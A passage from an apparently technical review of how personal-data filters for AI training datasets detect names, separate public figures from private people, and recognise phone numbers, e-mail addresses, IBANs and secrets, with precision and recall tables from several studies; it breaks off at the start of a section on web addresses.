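The largest gap was in Google's product, which missed 51% of the Asian and Pacific Islander names in the mortgage data and 19% of the White ones. But on the New York births, Amazon's product missed more White names than Asian or Hispanic ones. Presidio had smaller gaps in several comparisons, but in a separate sample of mortgage names it missed 29.5% of the Black names and 20.0% of the White ones, though that sample contained only 20 Black names.

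The sentence around a name affected detection even more than the name itself. Averaged over all names, the miss rate ranged from 6% in the easiest sentence to 100% in the hardest. Full names were also much easier to find than first names alone. A filter may therefore find "Ilse Varga" in a news report but miss "thanks, Ilse" at the end of a forum post.

Detection of unusual names has clearly improved since then, as Gemini 3.0's result on AmBench shows. But AmBench groups names by what they resemble and does not record who has them, so it cannot show whether the gaps between ethnic groups have closed. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter may miss names more often when they are rare in its training data or follow unfamiliar conventions, but its model card gives no scores by ethnic group. Mansfield and colleagues published their code, so a dataset builder could run the same kind of test on a current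 filter before using it.

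## Telling public figures from private people

Masking every name would remove much of what a model should learn about the world. A model can't learn who signed a treaty from "PERSON signed the treaty in 1992", and a chatbot trained on such text couldn't tell a voter who holds office. Many builders therefore try to mask the names of private people but keep those of public figures, whose role or fame makes their names general knowledge. De Bourcy and colleagues write that OpenAI wants models to learn "about the world, not about private individuals".

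Named-entity recognition marks names but doesn't distinguish public figures from private people. The distinction is often unclear from the text too. In "Tomas Reuter opened the new library on Monday", Reuter could be a government minister at the opening ceremony or a caretaker unlocking the doors. Dataset builders have tried looking the name up in a reference list, checking for a verification mark on a social media account, asking a language model, and training a classifier with separate labels for public figures and private people.

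Six cases are hard for all of these methods. The examples are fictional, and the last is from *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023).

- A private person with a famous name: "Tomas Reuter is back at work after his second stay on the psychiatric ward." Suppose that a well-known singer has the same name.
- A small-town mayor: "Edda Lind will close the Dunmere ferry for repairs."
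- Someone briefly in the news: "Owen Tarrant, a passer-by, pulled two boys out of the harbour."
- A child: "Ilse Varga, 11, won the backstroke at Dunmere on Saturday."
- A dead person: "Rosa Tarrant taught at Dunmere school until her death in 1987."
- A private fact about a famous person: a sentence in which a former US president has Alzheimer's disease.

### Reference lists

To build *POLygraph*, a dataset of Polish news articles and tweets for research on fake news, Dzienisiewicz, Graliński and colleagues (2024) treated every name as private unless it appeared in an index of people from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. An NER model found the names, and a program kept only those that matched a Polish or English entry in the index. The paper gives no error rates for this step.

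If a filter removes all names except those on a list of public figures, leaving a public figure off the list loses some information but exposes nobody. Private people lose their privacy when they share a name with someone on the list.

DBpedia covers people with a Wikipedia article, including footballers who played a few professional matches decades ago. Researchers built the more selective Pantheon lists to study global fame, choosing people by the number of Wikipedia language editions with an article about them. *Pantheon 1.0, a manually verified dataset of globally famous biographies* (2015) required more than 25. *How the medium shapes the message* (2015) describes the second version, which required at least 15 as of July 2016 and added occupations such as YouTuber. Hong and colleagues used a 2020 edition with about 48,000 living people and removed ambiguous names such as "50 Cent" by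 hand.

Lists also go out of date. Pantheon 1.0 stops in early 2013, so it omits Pope Francis and Narendra Modi. A builder who used it to decide which names to keep in the web snapshots behind CommonPool, which run from 2014 to 2022, would have masked both names while the men were serving as pope and prime minister of India.

Any list built from Wikipedia also reflects whom its editors chose to write about. Only about a fifth of the biographies in the English edition are about women, so a filter that relies on such a list will probably mask women in public roles more often than their male counterparts. Names are also hard to match because news reports often give only a surname after the first mention. A list of full names would miss "Lind said", but a list of surnames would match thousands of private people.

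### One name, several people

A name lookup makes the same decision for everyone who shares a name. Suppose a crawl contains 10,000 pages with the name "Tomas Reuter", of which 9,000 are about a singer and 1,000 are about 40 private men. No page mentions both music and a hospital stay.

| Kind of page | About the singer | About a private man | Share about a private man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions an album or tour | 6,300 | 10 | 0.2% |
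| Mentions a hospital stay | 45 | 60 | 57% |
| Mentions neither | 2,655 | 930 | 26% |
| All pages | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% |

Suppose a filter masks every name that is not on a list of public figures. The name Tomas Reuter appears on 10,000 pages and belongs to 41 people, one of them a singer who is the subject of 90% of those pages. If the singer is on the list, the filter keeps the name on every page, which is correct for the pages about him but leaves the other 40 people exposed. If he is not on the list, the filter masks the name everywhere, and the dataset loses every mention of him.

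The error rate is also worst on the pages that can do the most harm. A page chosen at random has a 10% chance of being about a private man. Private men's pages mention a hospital stay 6% of the time and the singer's pages 0.5% of the time, so for a page that mentions one, the chance is

(0.10 × 0.06) ÷ (0.10 × 0.06 + 0.90 × 0.005) = 0.57

On these pages, the lookup picks the wrong man more often than the right one.

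The surrounding words can help distinguish the singer Tomas Reuter from private men with the same name. A filter that kept the name only on pages about an album or tour would expose the private men on 10 pages instead of 1,000, but it would also mask the singer on 2,700 pages, including news reports that don't mention his music. The filter's list would also have to include facts about each person, such as that Reuter is a singer, as well as names.

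Lukas and colleagues illustrate the same problem with the sentence "Ohio resident Jim Carrey was convicted of embezzlement". A reader can tell from "Ohio resident" that the sentence is probably not about the actor, but comparing names alone would not reveal this.

### Verification marks

Twitter used to mark accounts that it had verified and considered to be of public interest. Dorn, Nobles and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Feasibility of Off-the-Shelf Algorithms for Masking Directly Identifiable Information*, used this mark to help decide who was a public figure. The first author labelled the 709 English tweets in a sample from 2 February 2018, counting a person's name as personal data only if the person was not a public figure. They note that national figures are easy to recognise but local ones, such as mayors, are harder.

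They then ran the tweets through Nightjar, a tool they had built from existing software. It finds usernames and phone numbers with pattern rules. For names, it runs two NER models and replaces any word that either model flags.

| Item | Labelled items | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of private persons | 58 | 0.144 | 0.735 |
| Usernames | 368 | 0.685 | 0.991 |

Only about one in seven of the words that Nightjar flagged as personal names belonged to a private person's name, a precision of 0.144. Dorn and colleagues attribute the low precision mostly to the NER models, which marked words that were not names at all. Accepting a flag from either model lowers precision further, as does the rarity of private names, with only 58 in 709 tweets. Nightjar never checks who is famous, so it must sometimes have mistaken public figures for private people, but the paper doesn't report how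 many false alarms were names of public figures. The 0.144 therefore can't serve as a measure of how hard it is to tell the two groups apart.

The username result may be a better measure. Twitter usernames start with an @ sign, so a pattern rule rarely mistakes anything else for one. Because the labels covered only usernames from unverified accounts, most of the false alarms were probably usernames from verified accounts, though Dorn and colleagues don't confirm this.

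When a text links to the account of the person it mentions, a verification mark on that account avoids confusion with other people of the same name. Most web pages have no such link, and searching for a verified account by name could turn up a namesake's account instead. Twitter, now X, began selling the mark to subscribers in late 2022, so in later scrapes it may show only that someone paid for it.

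### Asking a language model

A prompted language model can use both the words on the page and what it learned about a person in training. *Disclose with Care* (2026), a study of privacy controls for chatbots that conduct interviews, prompts a model to look for information related to "a real person not in a public context" and leaves it to work out what a public context is. For the PhreshPhish dataset, a small language model did a similar task on names in web addresses.

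If the text identifies Edda Lind as the mayor, the model can use that to classify her as a public figure. If the text gives only her name, the classification depends mainly on how often her name appeared in the model's training text and what was written about her there.

Lukas and colleagues treated personal details as public if a language model already produced them before further training. They trained versions of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, on court cases, company e-mails and reviews of health facilities, then measured how many personal details the models leaked. A celebrity's name in the output might have come from GPT-2's original training on web text, which would not be a new leak. To account for this, the researchers had the original model generate about 13 million tokens from 50,000 queries and excluded any personal details that appeared there.

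They point out that this undercounts two kinds of leak. The count leaves out the Ohio embezzler because he shares the actor's name. It also leaves out the former president's diagnosis because the model has already learned his name, even though the diagnosis would be sensitive.

In the same experiments, a name that appeared twice as often in the new training data also appeared about twice as often in the model's output. A model's familiarity with a name therefore depends heavily on repetition, which is a poor guide to whether the person has a public role. Thousands of news sites may name the victim of a notorious crime, while someone who has been mayor for twenty years may appear only in council minutes. Lukas and colleagues give the example of an address that circulates among a group of e-mail users, so many people know it even though it isn't public.

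Using a model to identify public figures could also become circular. Suppose an earlier dataset contained hundreds of copies of a private person's leaked details. A model trained on it might classify that person as a public figure because the name appeared so often. A filter that used this model would then leave the name in the next dataset.

Models also fail to recognize people who became famous recently, such as those who took office after the training data ends. Pantheon 1.0 similarly omits Pope Francis.

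### Training the distinction into the labels

Privacy Filter learned from labelled examples which names count as private, and it has no list of famous people. The labels for e-mail addresses, phone numbers and street addresses work the same way. An e-mail address, for example, counts as private if someone uses it for personal communication or if it identifies a private person.

De Bourcy and colleagues say that OpenAI has also trained an internal version with separate labels for public and private items of the same type, such as "public address" for an official state residence. OpenAI's *Privacy Designed with Intelligence* (2025) describes a filter for the company's own training data that separates official business addresses from private contact details. Neither document gives error rates for these distinctions. According to the model card, the released filter may mask public entities when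 the context is ambiguous.

Separate labels for public and private people help show whether a filter overlooked a name or left it unmasked because it judged the person to be public. The released version's output doesn't show this, which makes Uppala's test on English names in MultiCoNER hard to interpret. The filter had a recall of 0.281 and a precision of 0.677, but some of the names it missed may belong to public figures and have been right to leave in. A researcher could check by replacing the names in the same sentences with invented ones. If recall then rose sharply, the filter had probably been recognising famous people.

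In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) use a detector to mark every identifier whose type is clear, then a separate program to decide which ones matter for privacy. A dataset builder can therefore change the privacy rule without retraining the detector. Hsu and Berlin's 12 categories include phone numbers and passport numbers but not personal names, so they have not tested this design on public figures.

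Users can change Privacy Filter's rule only by training the filter further. De Bourcy and colleagues trained it on SPY, a set of synthetic medical and legal questions in which only the asker's details count as personal data. The table gives scores per token.

| Share of SPY training data used | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | 0.795 | 0.545 |
| 1% | 0.888 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
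| 10% | 0.963 | 0.960 | 0.962 |
| 50% | 0.983 | 0.982 | 0.983 |

Precision improved most, mainly because the filter stopped masking other people's details. Recall also rose, partly because the filter learned SPY's unusual account numbers. Even 1% of the training data was enough for the filter to learn most of the new rule.

Uppala got a much weaker result with another model. XLM-RoBERTa, trained on 3,592 medical texts from SPY, reached an F1 of 0.477, barely above the 0.464 that Privacy Filter reached without any SPY training. Uppala trained for three passes over the data, while de Bourcy and colleagues got their best results after 13 to 39 passes. The papers also use different scoring methods, so the model may not be the reason for the gap.

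A filter may do well on SPY and still be worse at recognising public figures. A SPY question usually shows who is asking, through phrases such as "my name is" or "my doctor". A sentence about Owen Tarrant rarely shows how well known he is, so a filter would have to get that information from another source and keep it up to date.

### The hard cases compared

The table shows what each method would probably do, judging by how it works. These are not test results.

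| Case | Reference list | Verification mark | Prompted language model | Privacy Filter's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private person with a famous name | Keeps the name | Masks it, unless the program searches for accounts by name | Can mask it if the text gives clues such as a job or town | Can use the same clues, but less well over long distances |
| Small-town mayor | Masks her name unless she has an entry | Masks it unless her account has a mark | Likely to keep it if the text gives her office | Uncertain, as OpenAI gives no rule for local officials |
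| Briefly in the news | Keeps the name for good if Wikipedia has an article | Masks it | Depends on how much coverage the model saw in training | Uncertain |
| Child | Masks the name, unless the child is famous | Usually masks it | Can follow an instruction to mask children if the text gives an age | Has no separate rule for children |
| Dead person | Keeps historical figures and masks others | Masks even historical figures, who had no accounts | Can often tell from dates | Has no separate rule for the dead |
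| Private fact about a famous person | Keeps the name and the fact | Keeps both | Can mask either if the prompt asks for it | Keeps both, since none of its eight categories covers health |

The prompted model does best here because a developer can write a rule for each case, but that doesn't mean it would follow those rules reliably over millions of pages.

Fame is a poor reason to treat a child as a public figure. A child actor or a politician's daughter may have a Wikipedia article, but she probably had little say in becoming known. Masking every name that appears next to an age under 18 would miss most children, because few texts state a child's age.

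The GDPR and Japan's privacy law protect only the living, but a sentence about a dead person can also contain information about living relatives. For example, a sentence about Rosa Tarrant's death from an inherited disease also shows that her children may have inherited it.

Whether Owen Tarrant counts as a public figure depends on time. The rescue may interest people for a week, and after ten years he might reasonably expect strangers to have forgotten it. But dataset copies made in the week of the rescue stay in circulation.

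### What the law treats as public

The GDPR has no general exemption for information that anyone can read on the web. An organisation that scrapes a public page needs a legal ground for using the personal data on it. It must also inform the people concerned, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The GDPR generally prohibits the use of sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, but lifts the ban for data that the person has "manifestly made public". This exception might cover a person's account of their own hospital stay on an open blog under their own name, but it would not cover a neighbour's account of that stay.

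California's privacy law takes nearly the opposite approach. Its definition of personal information excludes "publicly available" information, such as government records and anything a business reasonably believes the person, or widely distributed media, lawfully made available to the general public. Publicly available information can also include information that someone passed on, if the person it concerns had not restricted it to a particular audience. The definition also excludes lawfully obtained, truthful information of public concern. None of these tests depends on whether the person is famous. A builder who followed only California's law could keep many names that a public-figure filter would mask, including Ilse Varga's in a newspaper's swimming results.

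European law on search engines comes closest to the judgment a filter has to make. In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a complaint by Mario Costeja González that a search for his name led to newspaper notices from 1998 about an auction of property to recover his debts. The court held that people can ask a search engine to remove such links from the results for their name, except where the public's interest in the information prevails, for example because of "the role played by the data subject in public life".

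Later that year, the Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's data protection authorities, published criteria for these requests. The criteria include whether the person has a role in public life, whether the person is a minor, whether the information is sensitive or out of date, and whether it concerns the person's working life. Politicians, senior officials, business people and members of regulated professions, such as doctors, usually count as having a public role. Even for public figures, the authorities said that information about health or family should not normally appear in the results.

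These criteria would settle several of the hard cases. The mayor has a public role, however small her town, and the former president's diagnosis remains private though he is widely known. A person's role can also change. Costeja's lawsuit made him well known, and in 2015 the Spanish data protection authority refused his request to remove links to comments about the case, because the public now had an interest in it.

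A search engine can apply such criteria because a particular person asks it to remove particular links, and an employee can look into the background. A dataset filter gets only a name and a few hundred words of text. A search engine can also easily restore a removed link, whereas a masked name is gone from every copy of the dataset.

### Does being public make information fair to use?

Some reasons for keeping public information go beyond making a model useful. People need to know what officials do, and an assistant that can't name the mayor can't help them hold her to account. Masking can also protect the wrong people. A filter that removed every name next to a criminal conviction would shield a fraudulent banker as well as a teenager who once stole a bicycle. Dorn and colleagues consider removing all names a reasonable solution, but note that it makes a dataset less useful for research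 that depends on who the public figures are.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum rejects the idea that information is either public or private. Under her theory of contextual integrity, which *Privacy in Context* (2010) sets out in full, privacy means that information flows in ways that fit the setting in which people shared it. Describing a flow requires identifying the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information and the terms on which it passes. For example, a patient tells a doctor about an illness on the understanding that the doctor will keep it confidential. Passing that information to an employer breaks the norms of medical care, even when the patient is well known.

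A public-figure filter uses only one of these five things, the person the information is about, so it fails on the former president's diagnosis. It also fails on private people, because sharing their names can be appropriate. Ilse Varga's parents probably expect the swimming club to publish her result for other families to read. They may not expect a company to put it in a training dataset, where the possible recipients include everyone who uses the resulting model.

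The theory is hard to turn into a filter because the builder has often discarded the details that would show who wrote a page, and for whom, before the filter runs. The norms are also unsettled, since people had no shared expectations about model training when they wrote most of the pages in these datasets. Defenders of scraping can argue that anyone who posts on the open web accepts that strangers will read their posts, and that training a model on a post is another way of reading it.

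In *The Public Information Fallacy* (2019), law professor Woodrow Hartzog argues that the word "public" has no settled meaning in law. It may mean information that anyone could obtain, information that a government has designated as public, or whatever is not private. Yet people often treat the label as permission to collect the information. On this view, a court or company that calls information public is making a choice about values and should defend it as one.

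The same objection applies to filters. A Wikipedia-based list treats people as public if volunteers have written about them, while a verification mark relied on the judgment of Twitter's staff. A prompted model's answer depends largely on how often the name appeared in its training data. A builder who picks one of these methods is also choosing a definition of "public", even if the dataset's documentation never mentions it. In a related argument, Hong and colleagues want lawmakers to rethink the treatment of "publicly available" information so that the law limits AI development based on indiscriminate scraping.

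Builders can improve a filter without fully accepting either theory. They could consider both the person and the kind of information, keeping Edda Lind's name in a report about the ferry but masking it in one about her hospital stay. The filter would have to work out whether a sensitive fact concerns the person named, which the classifiers that Minamoto and colleagues trained on Japanese web text often got wrong. Builders could also treat sources differently, for example by keeping names in council minutes and masking all of them in patients' forums. That rule needs no judgment about fame, but builders have to record each text's source before cleaning removes that information.

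## Contact details and the strings that look like them

A pattern rule for US phone numbers matches ten digits in the right format, whatever they represent. It finds the number in "Call Owen on 214-555-0123", but it also matches 2147483647, the largest whole number that many computer programs can store, because 214 is a Dallas area code.

Rules that find phone numbers and e-mail addresses by their pattern also match strings that are not a person's contact details. Some are accidental matches that are not contact details, such as ISBNs, part numbers, timestamps and placeholders like 123-456-7890. Others are role contacts, which are working phone numbers and e-mail addresses that belong to an organisation or a job, such as a support hotline, a press office or an info@ address. Extra rules can remove many accidental matches, because phone numbers follow a published numbering plan and an ISBN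 usually has the letters "ISBN" in front of it. A support hotline passes these checks because it is a real phone number, so a filter needs the surrounding words to recognise it.

### Inside a phone detector

*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) describes R&R ("regexes and rules"), a set of detectors for e-mail addresses, North American phone numbers and IP addresses, which are the numbers that identify devices on the internet. R&R was developed from the older rules in WIMBD, the toolkit that Elazar and colleagues built to analyse their ten datasets.

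The R&R phone detector first applies a pattern that matches a space or line break followed by groups of three, three and four digits, with optional brackets, hyphens or dots. It rejects the match if another digit follows. The WIMBD pattern lacked this last check, so it could match the first ten digits of a longer number.

The detector then drops the match if any of 22 words or symbols, including "isbn", "patent", "serial", "tracking" and "#", appears in the 20 characters before it. It also requires at least a tenth of the 50 characters before the match to be letters, which excludes coordinates and long runs of numbers.

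Finally, it checks the number itself. In the North American numbering plan, neither the area code nor the next three digits, called the exchange, can begin with 0 or 1, and many other area codes are not in use. It also uses a short list to remove well-known placeholder numbers that would otherwise pass.

Several of the following strings come from the false matches that Elazar and colleagues published.

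| String | What it is | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| 4012138149625 | Product barcode | Digit boundary |
| 1633812509 | Time in seconds since 1970 | Area code starts with 1 |
| ISBN 2253004227 | French book number | The word "isbn" |
| 123-456-7890 | Placeholder | Area code starts with 1 |
| 2345678910 | Placeholder with a valid Ohio area code | Placeholder list |
| 2083899728 | Value printed by a computer program | Nothing, since 208 is the area code for Idaho |

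Each check can also make the detector miss real phone numbers. The pattern needs a space before the digits, so it misses "Tel:214-555-0123". One of the 22 context words is "pin", and the published list suggests that the detector also matches it inside longer words. If so, the word "camping" would make it ignore the number in "Tent for camping, call 214-555-0123". A leaked list of bare phone numbers would fail the test for letters.

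The rules also work for only one numbering plan, so R&R would miss the pram seller's London number, 020 7946 0123. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) searches for numbers in several languages by requiring a plus sign and a valid country code. It reports far fewer false matches, but this method would miss most numbers in local advertisements, where people usually leave out the country code.

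These problems don't show up in a test on tidy text. Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, found that pattern rules caught every e-mail address and phone number in 100 synthetic résumés, but the résumés all had the same layout and used US formats that the patterns covered.

Other contact details also have look-alikes. An IPv4 address is four numbers from 0 to 255 separated by dots, so the WIMBD rules mistook a game's version number (3.8.10.1) and a section number in a programming standard (8.6.2.2) for IP addresses. R&R's word list contains neither "version" nor "section", so those words would not lead it to remove either match. E-mail rules match software package versions such as `ui@0.7.3`, and the identifiers of old newsgroup messages can have exactly the form of an e-mail address.

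### Hand-checked results on the Pile

Subramani, Ghate and Diab ran both sets of detectors on the Pile and checked 1,750 detections by hand, 250 for each type of item and each system. They spread the sample over five kinds of source, such as academic text and dialogue. R&R was more precise in 17 of 20 comparisons. The improvement was statistically significant for e-mail addresses and phone numbers but not for IP addresses. The researchers later used the 483 real items among R&R's detections to test what models memorise.

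They combined the hand checks with R&R's total detections to estimate how many were real.

| Item | Flagged by R&R | Expected to be real | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail addresses | 16,389,977 | 12,623,478 | 77% |
| IP addresses | 7,801,628 | 4,411,309 | 57% |
| Phone numbers | 1,275,862 | 278,332 | 22% |
| Phone numbers with +1 | 172,326 | 28,987 | 17% |

Even with all of R&R's checks, a builder who masked every string it flagged as a phone number would remove about a million strings that are not phone numbers. The +1 prefix did not help here.

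Subramani and colleagues measured only precision. Measuring recall would have required showing the personal data to a large pool of annotators. Their counts of real items therefore estimate only what R&R caught, and the Pile may contain many more.

Elazar and colleagues found 58.5 million phone number matches in the Pile with the WIMBD rules. They checked 100 of them and judged 65% to be right, which implies about 38 million real numbers. If they are right, R&R finds less than 1% of the phone numbers in the Pile. But Subramani, Ghate and Diab put the precision of the same rules close to zero. The two teams drew their samples differently, and the 2026 paper does not explain the disagreement.

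An earlier study, *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora* (Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues, 2023), gives some support to the higher figure. It reports 23 million phone detections from running Presidio on the Pile. However, the study measured Presidio's precision (95.5%) only on C4, which contains far less code and scientific text than the Pile. Presidio also recognises foreign formats that R&R ignores. The number of real phone numbers in the Pile is therefore uncertain by a factor of more than 100. The estimates for e-mail addresses are much closer, at 12.6 million from R&R and 19.9 million from WIMBD.

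### Check digits

Some identifiers contain a built-in test. An international bank account number (IBAN) has two check digits after its country code. To verify an IBAN, a program moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a number (A = 10, B = 11 and so on up to Z = 35), divides the result by 97 and checks that the remainder is 1. About one in 97 random strings passes.

In the 2023 study, Subramani and colleagues hand-checked 200 detections of each type in C4, for Presidio and for a set of plain patterns. The table gives precision.

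| Item | Presidio | Plain patterns |
|---|---|---|
| E-mail address | 99.0% | 74.5% |
| IBAN | 98.5% | 7.5% |
| Phone number | 95.5% | 67.5% |
| IP address | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Credit card number | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| US Social Security number | 0% | 0% |

Most of the difference on IBANs comes from the checksum. The plain pattern flagged 53,806 strings, while Presidio, which also tests the checksum, flagged 4,777. After correcting for precision, both counts give an estimate of 4,000 to 5,000 real IBANs, so the checksum seems to have removed the false matches without losing many real ones.

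Credit card numbers have a weaker test, the Luhn algorithm, which uses one check digit. Starting from the right, a program doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds these results to the remaining digits. The total must be a multiple of 10, so 4111 1111 1111 1111 passes with a total of 30. But one in ten random digit strings also passes, and long product codes are far more common on the web than card numbers. Social Security numbers have no check digit.

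Presidio did poorly on IP addresses because it often labelled a single colon as an IP address. The newer IPv6 addresses use colons as separators, which probably explains the error.

### Precision when real items are rare

A detector's precision depends on its recall r, its false-alarm rate f (the share of look-alikes that it flags) and the share p of candidate strings that are real:

precision = (r × p) ÷ (r × p + f × (1 − p))

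Suppose a phone number detector has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and one candidate string in 1,000 is a real phone number. Among a million candidates, it finds 950 of the 1,000 real numbers and also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 look-alikes. Its precision is 950 ÷ 10,940, or about 9%. Its precision would be much higher where real numbers are more common.

| Share of candidates that are real | Precision |
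|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |

In the last case, better recall would hardly improve precision. Precision would still be 9% with perfect recall, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

The WIMBD results show the same pattern in real data. Elazar and colleagues applied one phone-number rule to all ten datasets and checked up to 100 matches in each. The table includes two new datasets, LAION-2B-en (image captions) and The Stack (source code).

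| Dataset | Content | Phone matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Web pages | 21.4 million | 92% |
| The Pile | Mixed sources | 58.5 million | 65% |
| The Stack | Code | 505.3 million | 9% |
| LAION-2B-en | Image captions | 14.7 million | 7% |

The rule found more than 11 real numbers for each false match in C4, but about ten false matches for each real number in The Stack. A builder therefore can't use the rule's precision on web pages to predict how many harmless strings it would remove from code. Subramani, Ghate and Diab suggest choosing which detectors to run on each part of a dataset, though they haven't tested this.

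### Details that belong to an organisation

Elazar and colleagues note that some of their matches belong to organisations such as government offices. They counted a match as correct if it was the right type of item, so the 92% for C4 probably includes many numbers for hotlines and reception desks. The share of matches that are private people's numbers must be lower, but they did not measure it.

A builder could use a few rules to recognise and keep role contacts, such as e-mail addresses that begin with "info", "press" or "support", and phone numbers with a toll-free prefix such as 800. But many small organisations use an ordinary landline, and the digits don't show whether it belongs to an organisation or a private person. For this reason, *PhreshPhish* left contact details in its legitimate pages.

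One way to teach a model to tell personal phone numbers from others is to record who each number belongs to. *ReCoPII* (2026), a framework for building Korean training data for PII filters, uses a language model to add public information about organisations to documents. Its instructions classify a person's mobile number as personal data but not a company's main switchboard number. They also link each added phone number to its workplace. A filter trained on such documents can't succeed by masking every phone number.

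Some cases are unclear even to a human reviewer. "Reuter Plumbing, 020 7946 0123, day or night" gives a business number that may also be the plumber's home number. He wants customers to have it, but a model that repeats it in another setting would be disclosing his private number. A council clerk's work email address, such as p.holt@dunmere.example, names the clerk and is personal data under the GDPR. It may stay in the dataset for years after the clerk leaves the job.

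Filters handle these cases differently. Privacy Filter masks a phone number only if it is associated with a private person. Hsu and Berlin also flag organisational numbers and leave the decision about what to do with them to a later step. That suits a company that checks outgoing messages, but a dataset builder would still need to write the later step.

### What the surrounding words add

How much context a detector needs depends on the type of item. Hsu and Berlin usually accept an e-mail address on its form alone because the form is so distinctive. They label a bare string of digits as a bank account number only if the text mentions something like banking or payments. In their labelling guide, 4111 1111 1111 1111 is not a card number if the sentence introduces it as an order number, even though it passes the Luhn test. An invalid number does count as a card number if the writer presents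 it as one.

De Bourcy and colleagues used three sets of short examples for Privacy Filter. The clue comes first in one set ("This is my home landline number: 442 222 47571"), comes last in another and is missing from the third. The table gives recall.

| Item | No clue | Clue before | Clue after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | 0.318 | 0.919 | 0.574 |
| E-mail address | 0.962 | 1.000 | 0.974 |
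| Account number | 0.797 | 1.000 | 0.916 |

A clue before a phone number almost triples recall, while the same clue after it helps much less. This may be because the model began as a left-to-right text generator. Precision for phone numbers was at least 0.92 in all three sets.

Low recall on numbers without clues is not necessarily a fault, since a bare number could belong to anyone. But text extraction often separates a number on a web page from its clue, such as a column heading. All the phone numbers to be found in these examples were private, so the test does not measure how hotlines are handled.

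Uppala measured Privacy Filter's F1 scores on five test sets, counting only exact spans, and the results show how much ownership matters.

| Test set | E-mail addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Kiji, customer support | 0.975 | 0.920 |
| PII-Masking-300k | 0.969 | 0.933 |
| Gretel, financial documents | 0.659 | 0.589 |
| SPY, medical questions | 0.504 | 0.485 |
| SPY, legal questions | 0.459 | 0.441 |

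An e-mail address looks the same in a medical question as in a support message, so the filter is probably no worse at spotting one. It loses points on SPY for masking a clinic's address or a lawyer's phone number, because neither belongs to the person asking the question. Its low scores on Gretel may have a similar cause, since financial documents contain many company contact details, but Uppala does not examine this.

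Hsu and Berlin compared detectors after adjusting each one, for each type of item, to wrongly flag at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. They then measured recall on two synthetic test sets, using labels from GPT-5 Mini.

| Test set and item | Hsu and Berlin's model | NVIDIA's GLiNER | Privacy Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open PII Masking 500k, e-mail | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.990 |
| Open PII Masking 500k, phone | 0.904 | 0.808 | 0.948 |
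| Nemotron-PII, e-mail | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.986 |
| Nemotron-PII, phone | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.866 |

All three detectors found nearly every e-mail address. Privacy Filter was the best of the three on phone numbers in one test set and the worst in the other. The labels include organisational numbers, which Privacy Filter leaves in by design, so some of its misses may be correct under its own definition.

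Context also helps distinguish placeholders from personal details. OpenAI trained Privacy Filter to ignore placeholders, but the example in its model card's introduction masks "123 456 7890" because the sentence presents it as Ben Morgan's number. A rule like R&R's would leave the number in. Tests rarely cover this distinction. According to *REDACT* (2026), a benchmark in 25 languages, earlier public benchmarks do not record whether a personal detail is real, hypothetical or already partly hidden.

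### Disguised and broken-up details

People often write e-mail addresses in forms like "ilse [at] dunmere [dot] example" so that programs collecting addresses won't recognise them. R&R's e-mail detector requires an @ sign, so it misses every address written this way.

De Bourcy and colleagues tested Privacy Filter on several such disguises. The scores cover all types of personal data in each set, not only contact details.

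| How the detail appears | Examples | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "[at]" or "[dot]" for a symbol | 85 | 0.561 | 0.976 |
| Similar-looking characters | 247 | 0.824 | 0.907 |
| Line breaks inside the detail | 219 | 0.453 | 0.812 |
| Letters in the phonetic alphabet | 115 | 0.273 | 0.694 |
| Digits as words ("two six eight") | 156 | 0.715 | 0.674 |
| Unusual spacing | 270 | 0.699 | 0.631 |

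The filter recognises almost all addresses written with "[at]" and "[dot]", but it misses about a third of the contact details that have digits spelled out as words or unusual spacing. Unusual spacing and line breaks matter most for scraped data, because programs that extract text from web pages and PDF files can add them by accident.

A builder could undo some disguises before running the filter, for example by replacing "[at]" with "@" and number words with digits. The builder would have to make these replacements in a temporary copy, or they would change ordinary sentences in the dataset.

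Misleading words can also cause the filter to make mistakes. In another test, someone asks for a message to their personal e-mail address but then introduces the address as the title of a painting. On 178 examples of this kind, the filter's recall was 0.687 and its precision was 0.728.

### Passwords and keys in code

Secrets such as passwords and access keys for online services have no common format. Many are random strings, but code also contains many harmless random strings, such as file fingerprints and sample keys from documentation. Privacy Filter's training included examples of real and fake secrets so that it could learn the difference.

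De Bourcy and colleagues tested the filter on CredData, a collection of code files where people have marked which suspicious strings are real credentials. After they corrected some of the dataset's labels, per-token precision was 0.750 and recall was 0.965. The filter found nearly all the secret text, but a quarter of what it masked was harmless.

Recall was much lower in the test with short sentences, at 0.708 with a clue before the secret and 0.361 without one. In code, the variable name is often a clue, as in `db_password = "heron-42-lake"`, which may explain the better result on CredData. A password pasted into a forum post without comment is more likely to go undetected.

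The filter also has trouble finding where a secret begins and ends. On CredData, its F1 was 0.844 per token but 0.624 for exact spans. Masking too little leaves part of a password in the text, while masking too much can remove a quotation mark or bracket and break the code.

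## Names and identifiers in web addresses

Web addresses sometimes contain names, e-mail addresses, user numbers and secrets. In a scraped dataset, each record usually has a field for the web address of its page, and the page's text can contain further links. Some datasets, such as CommonPool, consist mainly of web addresses.

### The parts of an address

Suppose an online shop shows a customer her order on a page with this address:

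`https://shop.dunmere.example/orders/ilse-varga?item=771&email=ilse%40dunmere.example&user=48213&session=9f3c&fbclid=Qx7b#delivery`

| Part | In this address | Purpose | Personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
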